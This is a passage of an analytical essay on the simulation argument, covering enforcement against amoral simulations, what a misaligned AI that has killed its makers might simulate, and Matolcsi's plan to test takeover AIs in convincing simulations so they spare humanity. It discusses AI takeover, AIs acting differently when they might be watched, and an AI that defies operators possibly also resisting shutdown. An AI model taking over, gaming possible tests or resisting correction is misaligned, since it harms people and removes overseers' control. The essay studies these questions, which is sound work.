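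People who believe that simulated people feel nothing will conclude from their own feelings that they are not simulated. They will also see no moral objection to running simulations. If they are wrong, neither conscience nor fear of being simulated themselves will restrain them, and any simulations they run will be amoral because they don't realise that the simulated people have feelings.

Some simulations might also be safe enough for a cautious simulator. Greene says that ancestor simulations are more dangerous than other large computations because their demand for computing power can grow without limit. But a simulation of ancient Rome that always ended before anyone invented the computer could include plagues, slavery and crucifixions and still need only a limited, fairly predictable amount of computing power. Greene's argument is therefore strongest against simulations of people at our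 own stage of history.

Bostrom suggested in 2003 that fear of simulators could lead people to behave better in general. If nobody can be sure of being unsimulated, everybody has to consider that simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even an unsimulated civilisation would have this reason to behave well, which would strengthen everyone else's reason, in what he calls a "virtuous circle".

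Fear of punishment by our simulators can deter us from mistreating the people we simulate only if we expect those simulators to care about morality. Simulators with no concern for us would be unlikely to punish us for such mistreatment, and might not even be watching. The more common we think amoral simulators are, the less reason we have to expect punishment, so the fear works best in a universe where most simulators are already good.

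### Norms shared across the cosmos

In his 2024 paper, Bostrom extends the idea beyond simulators. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences prevail on the largest scale. They might be simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs or gods. They may have agreed on norms, and a new superintelligence would have moral and self-interested reasons to respect those norms. The host could influence even regions it cannot reach, if the beings there care about something it controls and expect it to respond to how they behave.

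A cosmic norm against amoral simulations would be a very powerful restraint, but Bostrom does not claim that one exists. He says that members of the host can presumably run vast numbers of humanlike histories, and a host made up of keen simulators might see nothing wrong with doing so. He also suggests that the norms may let each member use some of its resources for its own purposes. Even a small share could be enough to run an enormous number of simulations.

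Bostrom expects superintelligences to follow norms when it is in their interest, but says that moral reasons will move only those with moral motives. Some of the self-interested reasons may also depend on a civilisation being uncertain about its own position. If it discovered that it was unsimulated and beyond anyone's reach, it could stop worrying about punishment. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the whole picture relies on assumptions about what superintelligences want and how similarly they and aliens think, and that these assumptions need better support.

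### Enforcement

If some people still want to run amoral simulations, others will have to stop them. How hard this is depends on how small a computer can do the job. Bostrom cites Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting cooling and power supply, that performs 10^21 instructions per second. If each instruction counts as one operation, the corrected cost of simulating all human mental history gives these approximate running times:

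| Computer | Operations per second | Time to simulate one human history |
|---|---|---|
| One sugar cube | 10^21 | 480,000 to 480 million years |
| A cubic metre of sugar cubes | 10^27 | 6 months to 480 years |
| A block 10 metres on each side | 10^30 | 4 hours to 6 months |
| One millionth of a planet-sized computer | 10^36 | 0.015 to 15 seconds |

The 10-metre block, about the size of a large house, could run between 2 and 2,000 histories per year. If nobody found it for a million years, it would run between 2 million and 2 billion. Someone with secret access to a millionth of a planet-sized computer could run a million histories in six months at most. Even a computer the size of a sugar cube could simulate 50 years in a village of 1,000 people, taking between two days and five years.

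A single world authority would have the best chance of finding people who break the ban. Advanced AI could help it watch everyone, and Bostrom mentions automatic censorship and lie detectors as tools that could make a government's control nearly permanent. The danger is that nobody could restrain the authority. If its leaders wanted amoral simulations, or came to want them after a thousand years in power, they could run as many as they liked.

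Decent people might also refuse to create such an authority. Forethought imagines a world government that would eliminate a 1 per cent risk of extinction but make the whole future 5 per cent worse by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. It concludes the world would be better off without that government. A civilisation that sincerely opposed amoral simulations could likewise decide that the surveillance needed to prevent them all would do more harm than good.

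Controls on large computers would be less intrusive. Inspectors could license the biggest machines and check what people ran on them. They would need a reliable theory of consciousness to tell a simulation with conscious people in it from a weather model or a game. They would also have to look for machines as small as a house, but such powerful computers would probably need a lot of cooling, so their heat might reveal them.

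Posthuman civilisations may be good at this kind of policing. Greene points out that nuclear weapons and destructive nanobots could also become simple enough for individuals to make. Civilisations that survive them will probably have learned to stop people from using dangerous technology. But a civilisation has to control weapons to survive. Unless Greene is right about the simulators above, it can ignore amoral simulations without suffering harm, so it might never try to stop them even if it could.

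Enforcement becomes much harder once a civilisation spreads between stars. If an inspector lived 1,000 light years from the house-sized computer, news of it would take 1,000 years to arrive, and a response would take at least another 1,000 to reach it. By then the computer could have run about 4,000 to 4 million histories. Independent powers would have to police themselves. If 1,000 powers each had a 99.9 per cent chance of enforcing the ban permanently, and their chances were independent, the probability that all succeeded would be only 37 per cent.

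A civilisation could reduce this problem by sending out only settlers or AI systems that already had the ban among their final goals. Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent usually has a reason to keep its final goals unchanged, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. The ban could then last without inspectors. But every expedition would need to have this goal, including those that left in secret or before anyone had thought of the problem. By the same reasoning, a power that didn't care about simulated people would tend to stay that way.

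Powers that could not force one another to stop might still bargain. Forethought suggests that a minority who care about digital minds could offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating those minds better, if good treatment takes few resources. Superintelligent AI might make such agreements impossible to break. A power that only mildly wanted to simulate human history might accept a few extra star systems in exchange for never doing so.

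The same concern would make the minority vulnerable to extortion. A power with no interest in simulations could threaten to fill its computers with suffering people unless the others paid it not to. If they refused, it might carry out the threat to make its next one credible.

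## What a misaligned AI might simulate after its makers are gone

In the extinction branch of the extinction-or-alignment argument, misaligned AI kills its makers before they simulate anybody, so no bans, bargains or shared norms are needed to restrain them. But extinction prevents simulations only if the species leaves no successor capable of running them, and an AI that has taken over a planet's computers is an obvious candidate.

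### Counting successors instead of survivors

The fraction f_P covers only civilisations that survive. To include everyone who could run simulations, we need f_S, the fraction of human-level civilisations that leave a capable successor of any sort. If f_M is the fraction whose misaligned AI kills them and keeps their technology, then

f_S = f_P + f_M

Survivors and AIs may behave differently, so their simulations need separate terms. Let a_M be the fraction of these AIs that run amoral ancestor simulations, and N_M the average number that each of those runs. The number of amoral simulations per unsimulated civilisation becomes

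R = f_P f_A N_A + f_M a_M N_M

Suppose that 1 per cent of civilisations survive, misaligned AI replaces 50 per cent, and the other 49 per cent leave nothing behind. Then f_P is 0.01, but f_S is 0.51. Suppose too that every survivor refuses to run amoral simulations, which makes the first term of R zero. If one misaligned AI in a million runs a billion simulations, the second term is

0.5 × 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 500

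In this scenario, 99 in 100 species have died and the survivors behave perfectly, but there are still 500 simulated civilisations for every original, and 99.8 per cent of people like us live in amoral simulations. That share would fall below 1 per cent only if fewer than about one AI in 50 billion ran a billion simulations.

Runaway nanotechnology or a nuclear war that killed everyone would leave no successor. An AI might also kill its makers too early, for example by releasing a plague before it had robots that could repair power stations, and then stop working when the electricity failed.

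The figure of one in a million is only an illustration, and it could be far too high. A posthuman civilisation may contain billions of individuals, any one of whom might want to simulate the past. An AI that has killed everyone else may have a single set of goals, with no other individuals to take an interest in history. Since those goals could be almost anything, few such AIs would value human history for its own sake. The rest would simulate it only if doing so helped with their other goals, as electricity would whether the goal was to make paperclips or to find prime numbers.

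### Learning about rivals before meeting them

*Our Reality*, which proposes a paperclip maximiser as our simulator, describes one way simulations could help such an AI. As it spreads through space, it may eventually meet other superintelligent AIs doing the same. How much of its material it should spend on weapons depends on how many rivals there are and what they want. If AIs could infer one another's values in advance, they might also avoid some wars and begin to trade before they met. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* adds that AIs that can never make contact could possibly trade too, if each predicted what the other would do and acted as if they had made a deal.

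A misaligned AI could not study every possible design for a rival superintelligence, because there are too many. But most rivals presumably began as AIs that some biological species built, and evolution produces a narrower range of minds. The AI could therefore simulate many evolved species until just before they built a superintelligence, and work out what each was about to build. It would have good reason to stop there, because a simulated superintelligence might find a way to do damage outside the simulation, and other AIs might treat creating one as a hostile act.

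This research might not take a billion simulations. If a tenth of species build a certain kind of AI, a million independent runs are enough to estimate that fraction with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. Studying rare events would take more runs, and a billion would contain about 1,000 examples of something that happens once in a million runs. The AI would also need separate runs for species with different biology and politics, and 100,000 runs for each of 10,000 kinds of species would make a billion.

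One reader of *Our Reality* explains how an AI could avoid wasting runs on predictable cases. To test a poker program, we could play 100,000 starting positions 100 times each, find the 10,000 with the most variable results, and play each of those another 1,000 times. We would learn nothing more by replaying a bad hand that the program always folds. An AI that simulated history this way would concentrate on moments when small events could change which superintelligence a species built. It might run the last decade before superintelligence far more often than the Middle Ages.

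These simulations are worth running only if there are rivals within reach. The essay concedes that intelligent life may be so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that an AI would expect never to meet another. We see no sign of other civilisations, which is some evidence for this. If misaligned AIs often replaced their makers and spread at a large fraction of the speed of light, we might expect to see one, or to have lost our planet to one already. Either such AIs are rare or they are very far away, and in both cases an AI has less reason to study them. If we are simulated, however, we may see no others only because our simulator chose not to include them.

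### Studying how civilisations fail

An AI could also simulate civilisations to try to solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in a universe with so many planets. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* calls these "Fermi simulations". They might test how often a nuclear arms race between two superpowers ends in a war from which nobody recovers. The answer would matter even to an AI that didn't care about the victims, because it would have fewer rivals to prepare for if most species destroyed themselves.

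According to the paper, future AIs will probably also investigate their own origins by simulating the arrival of the first superintelligence under different starting conditions. Such advanced beings could be interested in us even though we are much simpler than they are, just as biologists would love to know how the first cells formed.

These simulations could leave out most of history. The paper suggests simulating about 150 years, from the start of the twentieth century to the arrival of superintelligence. With an average population of 5 billion, that period contains 750 billion years of human life, which is 15 per cent of the 5 trillion in Bostrom's estimate for all human history. The share is this large because so many people have lived recently. An AI could run six or seven of these short simulations with the computation needed to simulate all of human history once.

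According to the paper, most simulations of this kind would probably end soon after a catastrophe or the creation of a superintelligence. By then the simulator would have learned what it wanted to know, and simulating a new superintelligence would take enormous computing power. A simulator that gave the inhabitants no moral weight would have no reason to keep them alive.

### Predicting people in too much detail

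An AI might create conscious people without setting out to simulate a world. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for moral harm done by an AI's own thinking, for example when it contains conscious beings who suffer. *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. An AI could also create such people for blackmail, or to make someone outside the simulation wonder whether they are simulated too.

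Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an online encyclopedia article, explains how ordinary prediction could have the same result. To predict how a person will respond to an offer, an AI needs a model of that person. One common method, Monte Carlo simulation, runs many possible versions of a system and counts how often each result occurs. A version detailed enough to predict a person well may also be detailed enough to be conscious. The AI might run many versions of each person, so the models could greatly outnumber the human population. Even dull tasks can involve modelling minds, since reading the instructions on a toaster oven means working out what their writer intended.

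A more efficient AI might calculate with probabilities for what a person believes or wants, without ever modelling one exact person. According to Arbital, even this kind of model may contain enough of the processes in a human mind to be conscious. We cannot tell whether it would be without knowing which computations are conscious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, has proposed looking for a test that could certify some programs as definitely not people. Such a test would be hard to devise, and a misaligned AI would have no moral reason to use it.

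A misaligned AI would no longer need to predict its makers once they were dead, but Arbital gives several reasons why it might model whole alien civilisations. If it suspected that aliens were nearby, or that it was itself in a simulation, it might try to work out who the aliens or simulators were. Its decision theory might also require it to consider what aliens would do after simulating its choices.

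Mind crime would often add nothing to R, because a conscious model need not have experiences like ours. A mind that exists for ten seconds to react to a price does not experience life in the twenty-first century, and it would take about 150 million such minds to produce as much experience as one 50-year life. An AI could still cause an enormous amount of suffering with such models. Its models of whole civilisations would be the only ones that counted as ancestor simulations, provided they ran long enough and in enough detail to contain people with lives like ours.

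### The case for a paperclip maximiser

The central argument of *Our Reality* has four premises:

1. Humans are likely to create a paperclip maximiser.
2. Humans are fairly typical of species with advanced technology, so other species often create one too.
3. Paperclip maximisers will spend significant resources on working out what other superintelligences they will meet.
4. We are most likely to be in the type of simulation that contains the most observers like us.

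The essay concludes that our universe is probably a simulation run by a paperclip maximiser to see what sort of superintelligence we build. "Paperclip maximiser" is only a label here, and according to the essay, the AI's real goal is almost certainly something else.

The argument also requires that an AI would study its rivals by running simulations with conscious people in them. The essay lists eight reasons why it might be wrong, and several concern this premise. The AI might be able to estimate directly which superintelligences evolved species tend to build. Game theory might lead all superintelligences to behave alike, in which case their origins wouldn't matter. Efficient simulations might not contain any conscious people.

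The fourth premise also requires comparing misaligned AIs with every other possible simulator. One reader suggests that a civilisation might simulate others to see how they approach philosophy. Another points out that an aligned AI would also want to know about its rivals. If so, curiosity about rivals is a reason to expect simulations from powerful AIs in general, and how many come from misaligned AIs depends on how common such AIs are.

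The essay also lists more than a dozen supposed signs that we live in such a simulation. For example, we see no aliens, we live early in the history of the universe, and technology is advancing as if somebody had sped it up. History has no satisfying plot, which would be strange if our world were entertainment. The essay counts suffering as another sign, because a paperclip maximiser would be indifferent to it.

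A sign of this kind is evidence that we are simulated only if we would be less likely to see it in an unsimulated world. But a simulator who wants accurate results will copy what unsimulated species see. Any unsimulated species that builds AI will live through the years just before it does so, and its history will have no plot either. The essay counts both the complexity of our world and the simplicity of its physical laws as signs of simulation, because an accurate model would need the complexity and simple laws would save computing power. It admits that the second point conflicts with the first.

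Our position in time looks like better evidence, but its strength depends on whom we compare ourselves with. About 8 billion of the 100 billion people who have ever lived are alive now. If a simulator mostly ran our own period, nearly everyone in its simulations would live at a time like ours, compared with only 8 per cent of the people in our history. Our position therefore seems about 12 times as likely if we are in such a simulation. However, *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* points out that we should compare ourselves only with people who could wonder whether they were simulated, which excludes a seventeenth-century peasant. It is unsurprising that people who have heard of the simulation argument live in the age of AI. An online essay about superintelligence offers its readers' unusual interest in the subject as another sign that they are simulated, but that interest is also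 unsurprising among readers of such an essay.

The essay also predicts that the simulation would end or restart after we lose control to an AI or make certain that we will never build one, but nobody inside would be left to record the result. There may also be glitches, as long as they don't affect which AI we build, so someone who works at OpenAI should be less likely to notice one than someone at a malaria charity. This would be hard to check, because people report strange events for many other reasons. Bostrom mentions hallucination, faulty memory and fraud.

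*Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, by Miller and Turchin, asks a misaligned AI that might be simulating us to keep us running. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had suggested a similar idea but calls his version "a big pile of speculation". He adds that being simulated would make little practical difference. He would act roughly the same either way, because the simulation is most useful if its physics matches the real world's.

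### Whether cruder models would be enough

When engineers test an aircraft on a computer, they don't simulate its molecules. A reader of *Our Reality* objects that an AI could likewise simulate history in less detail and use the computing power it saved to run vastly more simulations, perhaps with nobody conscious in them. The AI only wants a forecast, so it has no reason to simulate conscious people unless they make the forecast better.

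One reply is that history is less regular than the flow of air over a wing. In 2024 a bullet narrowly missed killing Donald Trump, and the choice of president may affect how a country develops AI. But if tiny events can change the outcome, even a detailed simulation can't predict what a particular distant species will do. The AI can only learn how often different outcomes occur, which crude models can sometimes estimate well. A casino can predict how often red will come up without simulating the path of each roulette ball.

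The AI might compromise by simulating only important decision-makers in detail. Suppose each simulation contains just 1,000 conscious people, roughly the number that *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* estimated were working to reduce global catastrophic risks in 2019. With 500 simulations per original civilisation, there would be 500,000 conscious simulated people for every 100 billion unsimulated ones, or one for every 200,000. Almost every conscious person would therefore be unsimulated, but the simulated decision-makers would outnumber the original 1,000 by 500 to 1.

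Bostrom makes a similar point about extremely prominent people such as Elon Musk. If some simulations feature only outstanding individuals in detail, those individuals have an extra reason to suspect they are simulated. A nurse who is sure she is conscious has evidence that she is not a background character in one of these simulations.

An AI might also be unable to leave consciousness out of its simulations. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* accepts that if consciousness took a lot of computing power and served no purpose, most simulated people would lack it, and our being conscious would be evidence that we are not simulated. But it argues that consciousness may come automatically with the right computation. If so, a detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious, though a crude model might not perform that computation.

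The same paper considers whether a simulated mind should count as much as a biological one when we work out the odds of being simulated. Suppose a computer were sliced lengthwise into two thinner computers, each running the same mind on half the energy. If the halves count as two minds, then perhaps the original computer already contained two, or four, depending on how we imagined dividing it. The paper proposes weighting each mind by the energy its computation uses. A simulation that used a millionth of a brain's energy would then count for a millionth as much.

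The paper replies that large numbers could compensate, since a billion of these simulations would still outweigh one real world by 1,000 to 1. But 500 of them would together have only 0.0005 times the weight of one real world. So if this speculative view is right and the AI's computers are that efficient, the earlier example no longer gives us any reason to think we are simulated.

### Better uses for the computer

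A misaligned AI could use its computers to plan wars, negotiate with rivals or directly pursue whatever it values. Even if simulating us would teach it something, the simulation would have to be a better use of resources than the alternatives, including ways to learn the same thing with less computation. An AI would not simulate us merely because it could, just as rich people don't pay someone to arrange thousands of stones in prime-numbered piles merely because they have the money.

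The simulations would nevertheless take very little of the AI's computing power. A planet-sized computer could run a billion human histories in less than a billionth of its working time over a million years. That would be negligible for an AI with thousands of galaxies, and the simulations could easily be worth running if they made it even slightly less likely to lose a war. The computing power they use therefore matters only if they offer almost no benefit, or if another method gives the same benefit with less computation, as a cruder model would.

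A related objection is that an AI would probably run many other kinds of simulation with intelligent people in them. Some might have no history before last week, or a simulator who appears in the sky. Our world seems to have a coherent past that goes back to the Big Bang, which is some evidence that it is real, because every unsimulated world has a real past and only some simulated ones appear to have one. But if there were 500 simulations for every unsimulated world, and only one in 100 looked unsimulated, five would look like ours for every unsimulated world, and we would still have a five in six chance of being simulated. Strange simulations don't reduce the number of ordinary-looking ones, so the simulation argument doesn't require most simulations to be of ancestors.

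### Simulators with a different history

A misaligned AI studying its rivals would mostly simulate species other than its makers. Bostrom says he concentrated on ancestor simulations because the method is more secure for them. If simulators can create people and worlds very unlike their own, we have little to go on except guesses about their motives. He is also less sure that any principle of indifference applies to observers whose experiences are very different.

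*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* responds with a "universal" simulation argument. Either we live in a simulation, or no, or almost no, civilisations, AIs or natural processes anywhere in the universe create simulations. The simulators don't have to resemble us, just as designers of computer games about dragons don't have to live among dragons. They may not even have copied us from a real Earth, since an alien AI could have invented our planet while trying out different starting conditions for evolution.

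The paper supports this with a version of Occam's razor, which holds that of the many possible worlds that could produce a given observation, those that need the fewest resources to produce it should be the most numerous. Most of us have seen nuclear explosions only in films and photographs, because an image of an explosion takes far fewer resources to make than a bomb. If simulated worlds likewise take fewer resources than real ones, they should be more common too. The paper acknowledges that we still see some things, such as the sun, mostly directly.

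This version of the argument makes the extinction branch much harder to defend. Even if every human dies and leaves no successor, an alien AI could simulate people like us. It might visit Earth long afterwards and reconstruct us from our DNA. Extinction prevents such simulations only if it destroys nearly every species, along with nearly every AI that replaces one. The paper acknowledges that if our extinction were inevitable, that would be some evidence that extinction is this widespread, because we are probably typical.

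However, the universal argument also doesn't adequately support the step from simulations in general to simulations of people like us. A universe could contain a trillion simulated dragons without making it any more likely that we are simulated. Even if simulations take little computing power, somebody must still want to create people with lives like ours.

An AI that was honestly trying to estimate what evolution produces would have such a reason. Suppose that a fraction p of unsimulated species are like us, and that a fraction q of the AI's simulations are of species like us. Then the ratio of simulated to unsimulated civilisations of our kind is

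R × q/p

If the AI's sample is accurate, q equals p and the ratio is R, however unusual we are. With R = 500, an AI that ran species like ours only a tenth as often as an accurate sample would include them would still produce 50 simulations for every original. The simulators' history doesn't matter in itself, because the indifference principle compares us with the people in the simulations and can apply whenever their experiences are like ours. Unfamiliar simulators mainly make q harder to know.

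A different problem is that an infinite universe could contain infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people, which would leave no ordinary ratio between them. The paper suggests counting only within the observable universe. Bostrom suggests measuring the proportion inside a sphere around the computer that runs our simulation, and seeing what value it approaches as the sphere grows. Both methods need an assumption about where to start counting, but cosmologists need a similar assumption to test theories of an infinite universe.

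### How much of the extinction branch survives

Extinction prevents amoral simulations when it leaves no working technology behind. When a misaligned AI takes over, simulations of people like us will be rare only if almost no such AI has a use for conscious simulations. This is quite plausible, because a superintelligence that can predict its rivals with crude models, or by reasoning about them directly, could choose those methods just to save computation, even if it cared about nobody. It is easier to believe that misaligned AIs would avoid conscious simulations for this reason than that all posthumans would avoid them out of kindness.

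The reason would also apply to all such AIs at once, so it doesn't require 50 billion of them to decide independently against running these simulations. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that methods using fewer resources are always good enough, and thinks that otherwise there would be 500 amoral simulations per original. If our existence doesn't favour either possibility, their credence that we live in one of these simulations is 0.1 × 500/501, or just under 10 per cent. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, it rises to about 98 per cent.

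## What an aligned AI might permit

Researchers use "aligned" for several different relationships between an AI and the people around it, and in most of them the AI would run an amoral simulation if the right person asked. The extinction-or-alignment argument assumes instead that an aligned AI carries out its makers' morality.

### Aligned with whom?

*Do We Want Obedience Or Alignment* (2025) describes two camps. One wants AI that executes the instructions people give it and never refuses or tries to get around them. The other wants AI with ethical values, which helps people only as far as those values allow. Such values could be the ones its makers happen to hold, or the correct ones, if there are any. That makes three kinds of aligned AI:

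- An obedient AI does what its operator tells it to do.
- A value-sharing AI acts on its makers' values and refuses orders that conflict with them.
- A moral AI does what is morally right, whatever its operator and makers think.

Suppose a historian asks for a thousand simulations of the Thirty Years' War, with conscious peasants whose suffering the historian considers irrelevant. The obedient AI would run them, and so would the value-sharing AI if its makers saw nothing wrong with the request. If simulated people matter morally, only the moral AI is bound to refuse to run them on those terms, because ignoring the peasants' interests would be wrong. It might still run the simulations if it weighed the suffering and found a good enough reason, but they would then no longer be amoral.

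It doesn't help if the AI understands the historian better. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), technical researchers largely agree that AI should grasp what people mean by their instructions and not follow them too literally. But a clearly expressed intention can still be faulty, and the historian's intention is perfectly clear. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) says that preferences can be faulty too, and adds that research has tended to focus on aligning AI with a single human operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the question of whether developers should also consider the well-being of people other than the user. Simulated peasants would be among those people, but they don't exist yet when the historian makes the request, so nobody can ask them what they want.

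The moral AI would be the hardest to build. Bradford Saad notes in a report for the Sentience Institute that if moral realism is true, even an idealised version of human preferences is only a proxy for the moral facts. Saad cites a survey in which 62 per cent of professional philosophers favoured moral realism and 26 per cent rejected it. If moral realism is false, "morally right" might have to mean something like "what the makers would approve of after careful reflection", and the moral AI would then be a more thoughtful version of the value-sharing AI.

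Saad also suggests a way to find out which of our moral beliefs are accidents of evolution, so that developers can leave those out of an AI. Researchers would simulate the evolution of humanlike creatures under many different conditions and see whether their moral beliefs differed. Saad lists these simulations among those that could become catastrophes, since they might contain vast numbers of suffering minds. A civilisation could therefore create a great deal of simulated suffering while working out what its AI should forbid.

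### An operator who does not care

Large, cruel projects usually need many people's help. Without AI, the historian would need programmers, technicians and managers, any of whom could refuse, resign or tell a newspaper. An obedient AI could do all their jobs without objecting.

If the historian doesn't lose interest, somebody else has to stop the simulation. A government could ban it, or the AI's makers could build in refusals that operators cannot switch off. Built-in refusals are a realistic safeguard because developers already train AI assistants to refuse some harmful requests, but they work only if the makers care about simulated people and the historian cannot get a different AI.

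This safeguard could be less popular with people who worry about losing control of AI, because an AI that defies its operator over a simulation might also defy an order to shut down. Engineers could try to build an AI that refuses to run the simulation but never resists being switched off or modified. But the historian could then modify the AI to run the simulation, unless someone else controlled the modifications.

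### A society whose morality leaves simulated people out

An AI that shares its makers' values won't protect simulated people if its makers give those people no moral weight. The Sentience Institute report describes a scenario in which developers give an AI the values of an otherwise virtuous human who is indifferent to suffering in subroutines, the smaller processes that run inside a larger program. Such an AI could behave well in a wide range of tests while its own calculations contained huge numbers of suffering minds.

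What would stop a society from running these simulations depends on why it excludes simulated people from moral concern. Some societies might think that all suffering is bad but believe that computers can't suffer. If their AI shared this concern about suffering and learned that they were wrong about computers, it would have a reason to refuse. Other societies might hold that only biological people count, and no discovery about consciousness would change that, just as knowing that slaves felt pain did not stop slave owners from keeping them. Such a society would have to change its values before it built an AI that kept the old ones in force permanently.

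An AI with good values could also permit suffering by mistake. Saad suggests that it might wrongly classify its subroutines as unconscious, or misjudge whether their experiences were pleasant or painful. A flipped sign in the code once caused OpenAI to train its language model GPT-2 to express negative sentiment while the developers were asleep. Anyone reading the model's output could notice that mistake, but a similar mistake about how a simulated mind feels might go unnoticed.

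In 2023, Saad put the probability that large-scale simulations with conscious minds will become feasible at about 60 per cent, if technological progress doesn't halt in the next century. If they do become feasible, Saad gives these rough probabilities, which overlap because people might run some knowingly and others unknowingly:

| Outcome if conscious simulations become feasible | Probability |
|---|---|
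| People run them on a large scale without believing they are conscious | 40% |
| People run them on a large scale intentionally | 60% |
| Nobody runs them on a large scale | 25% |

Multiplying 60 per cent by 40 per cent gives a 24 per cent chance of large-scale unwitting simulations. Most of these would presumably be amoral, though many might not resemble human history. Within the 25 per cent, Saad attributes about 5 points to a ban that humans enforce everywhere and about 15 to humans losing control to AI systems that choose not to run such simulations. On these figures, restraint is three times as likely to come from AI outside human control as from a human ban.

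### One owner among many

Suppose 1,000 owners divide a civilisation's resources, and each has an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. If 999 owners detest amoral simulations and one wants to run them, every AI is aligned, but the simulations still happen unless someone else stops them. With a thousandth of one planet-sized computer, that owner could simulate human history at least 2 billion times a year.

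The others could outlaw the simulations, though it would be difficult to police independent powers. A majority strong enough to enforce such a law could also ban good things. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the laws against MDMA in most rich countries, which someone who values only pleasure could see as a ban on some of the best goods money can buy. A law against all conscious simulations would stop the one bad owner, but it would also prevent the other 999 from creating happy simulated worlds.

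Alternatively, other owners who object to a simulation could pay its owner to stop. Forethought thinks the most likely route to a very good future is partial moral agreement combined with trade. Simulated people can't trade for their own protection because they own nothing outside their world. They depend on another owner caring enough to pay for it, and on the simulation's owner keeping the agreement.

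### Matolcsi's plan to protect people from misaligned AI

Some people would run simulations for good reasons. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes a plan for a successful civilisation to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations would have to be convincing enough that a newly powerful AI inside them could not tell it was simulated. If computer simulations weren't good enough, the civilisation could use real planets surrounded by fake stars.

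When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does. To pass their test, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave the humans unharmed and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to expect to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, they stop it and give it, at most, a computer to run on.

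A misaligned AI in an unsimulated world would then have a reason to spare its makers, because it might be in one of these tests. Suppose it wants to turn as many planets as possible into paperclips. Sparing humanity costs it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is a test. If p is the probability that it is in a test, its expected gain is

10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

so it should spare humanity if p is greater than 1 in 11.

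Leaving humans alive could require an AI to give up much more than a planet, however, because keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion through space. Matolcsi's essay cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. That is roughly one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, and competition from aliens might raise the loss to one part in 100 million. Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute for the total to reach one part in 10 million.

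### The critics' objections

Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, questioned whether successful civilisations would have enough resources for the payments. His argument uses the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. We might give humanity a 20 per cent chance of success because we don't know how hard alignment is, but nearly all branches could still have the same outcome. If success required 75 even-odds quantum events to all go our way, only one branch in about 4 × 10^22 would contain survivors, and they would be too few to buy even a single star for those who failed.

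Matolcsi replied that the rescuers don't have to be nearly identical to us. They could come from branches that separated from ours 200 years ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to think of the same plan. He also doubted that success could depend on so many coincidences, since an illness or a political accident might change how much safety work gets done.

After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew part of a related objection, that rescuers would waste their resources simulating civilisations that never existed. Rescuers could instead wait until a real species nearby was about to launch a misaligned AI, and then test that AI. But Soares thought they could then openly offer to buy the species' safety, without a simulation. He also warned that whichever aliens bought us might have strange plans for us.

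Wei Dai, known for work on decision theory, objected that nobody alive today can bind people in the distant future. He compared the plan to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that the adult might honour the vow if it asked for only a hundred-millionth of the money. Dai thought that even this fraction could matter a great deal to people who wanted to use every resource for what they valued most. Another participant pointed out that the AI would also be unsure whether the plan would go ahead, and that the offer could still be worth taking if the AI gave it a one-half chance.

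Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, advised against promising to carry out the plan. Agreements between parties who can only predict one another could expose people to blackmail, so Shlegeris recommended committing only to think carefully about the plan once advanced AI exists. Matolcsi then weakened his promise, saying he would support the plan and help fund it if nobody found a serious new objection and it used only a small fraction of the available resources.

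Lucius Bushnaq suggested that an AI that had won could also respond by simulating many young AIs without rewarding mercy, so that its earlier self would expect no reward either. With most of the universe's resources, it could easily run more simulations than the few surviving humans could. Matolcsi replied that rewarding AIs for good behaviour would take more resources than running the simulations, and that humans would give up more to save Earth than an AI would to have it destroyed. Bushnaq doubted that such a contest would be necessary and thought crude simulations would be enough for the AI. But if the contest did happen and the simulations contained conscious people, a plan designed to save lives would have encouraged a misaligned AI to run amoral simulations.

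### What the plan would cost its inhabitants

The simulations would be morally constrained, since Matolcsi wants everyone in them to end up glad to have existed. Ideally, the humans and animals would feel nothing, or consenting actors from outside would control them. If the AI could detect either arrangement, the simulators would instead create conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering.

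The number of simulated people could still be very large. If one civilisation in 100 succeeds and the other 99 lose control of their AI, each successful civilisation must run about ten simulations to raise p to 1 in 11. With 8 billion conscious people in each simulation, that is 80 billion people. If only one civilisation in a million succeeds, it must run about 100,000 simulations, with 800 trillion people. Some of them would probably die violently. Matolcsi accepts that an AI in a hurry to take over might use weapons of mass destruction even if each death reduced its reward.

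Later happiness may not put this right. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss a similar proposal to compensate mistreated AI systems with pleasure. They quote an example from Schwitzgebel, in which someone who punches a colleague can't justify it by having helped her get a pay rise, and has still wronged her even if they compensate her afterwards. On this view, giving the victims of a simulated war an afterlife would be good, but they would still have been wronged. People who care only about total welfare might disagree, but Matolcsi says the plan is a bad deal for them anyway, since it gives up ten planets that could hold happy people to save one.

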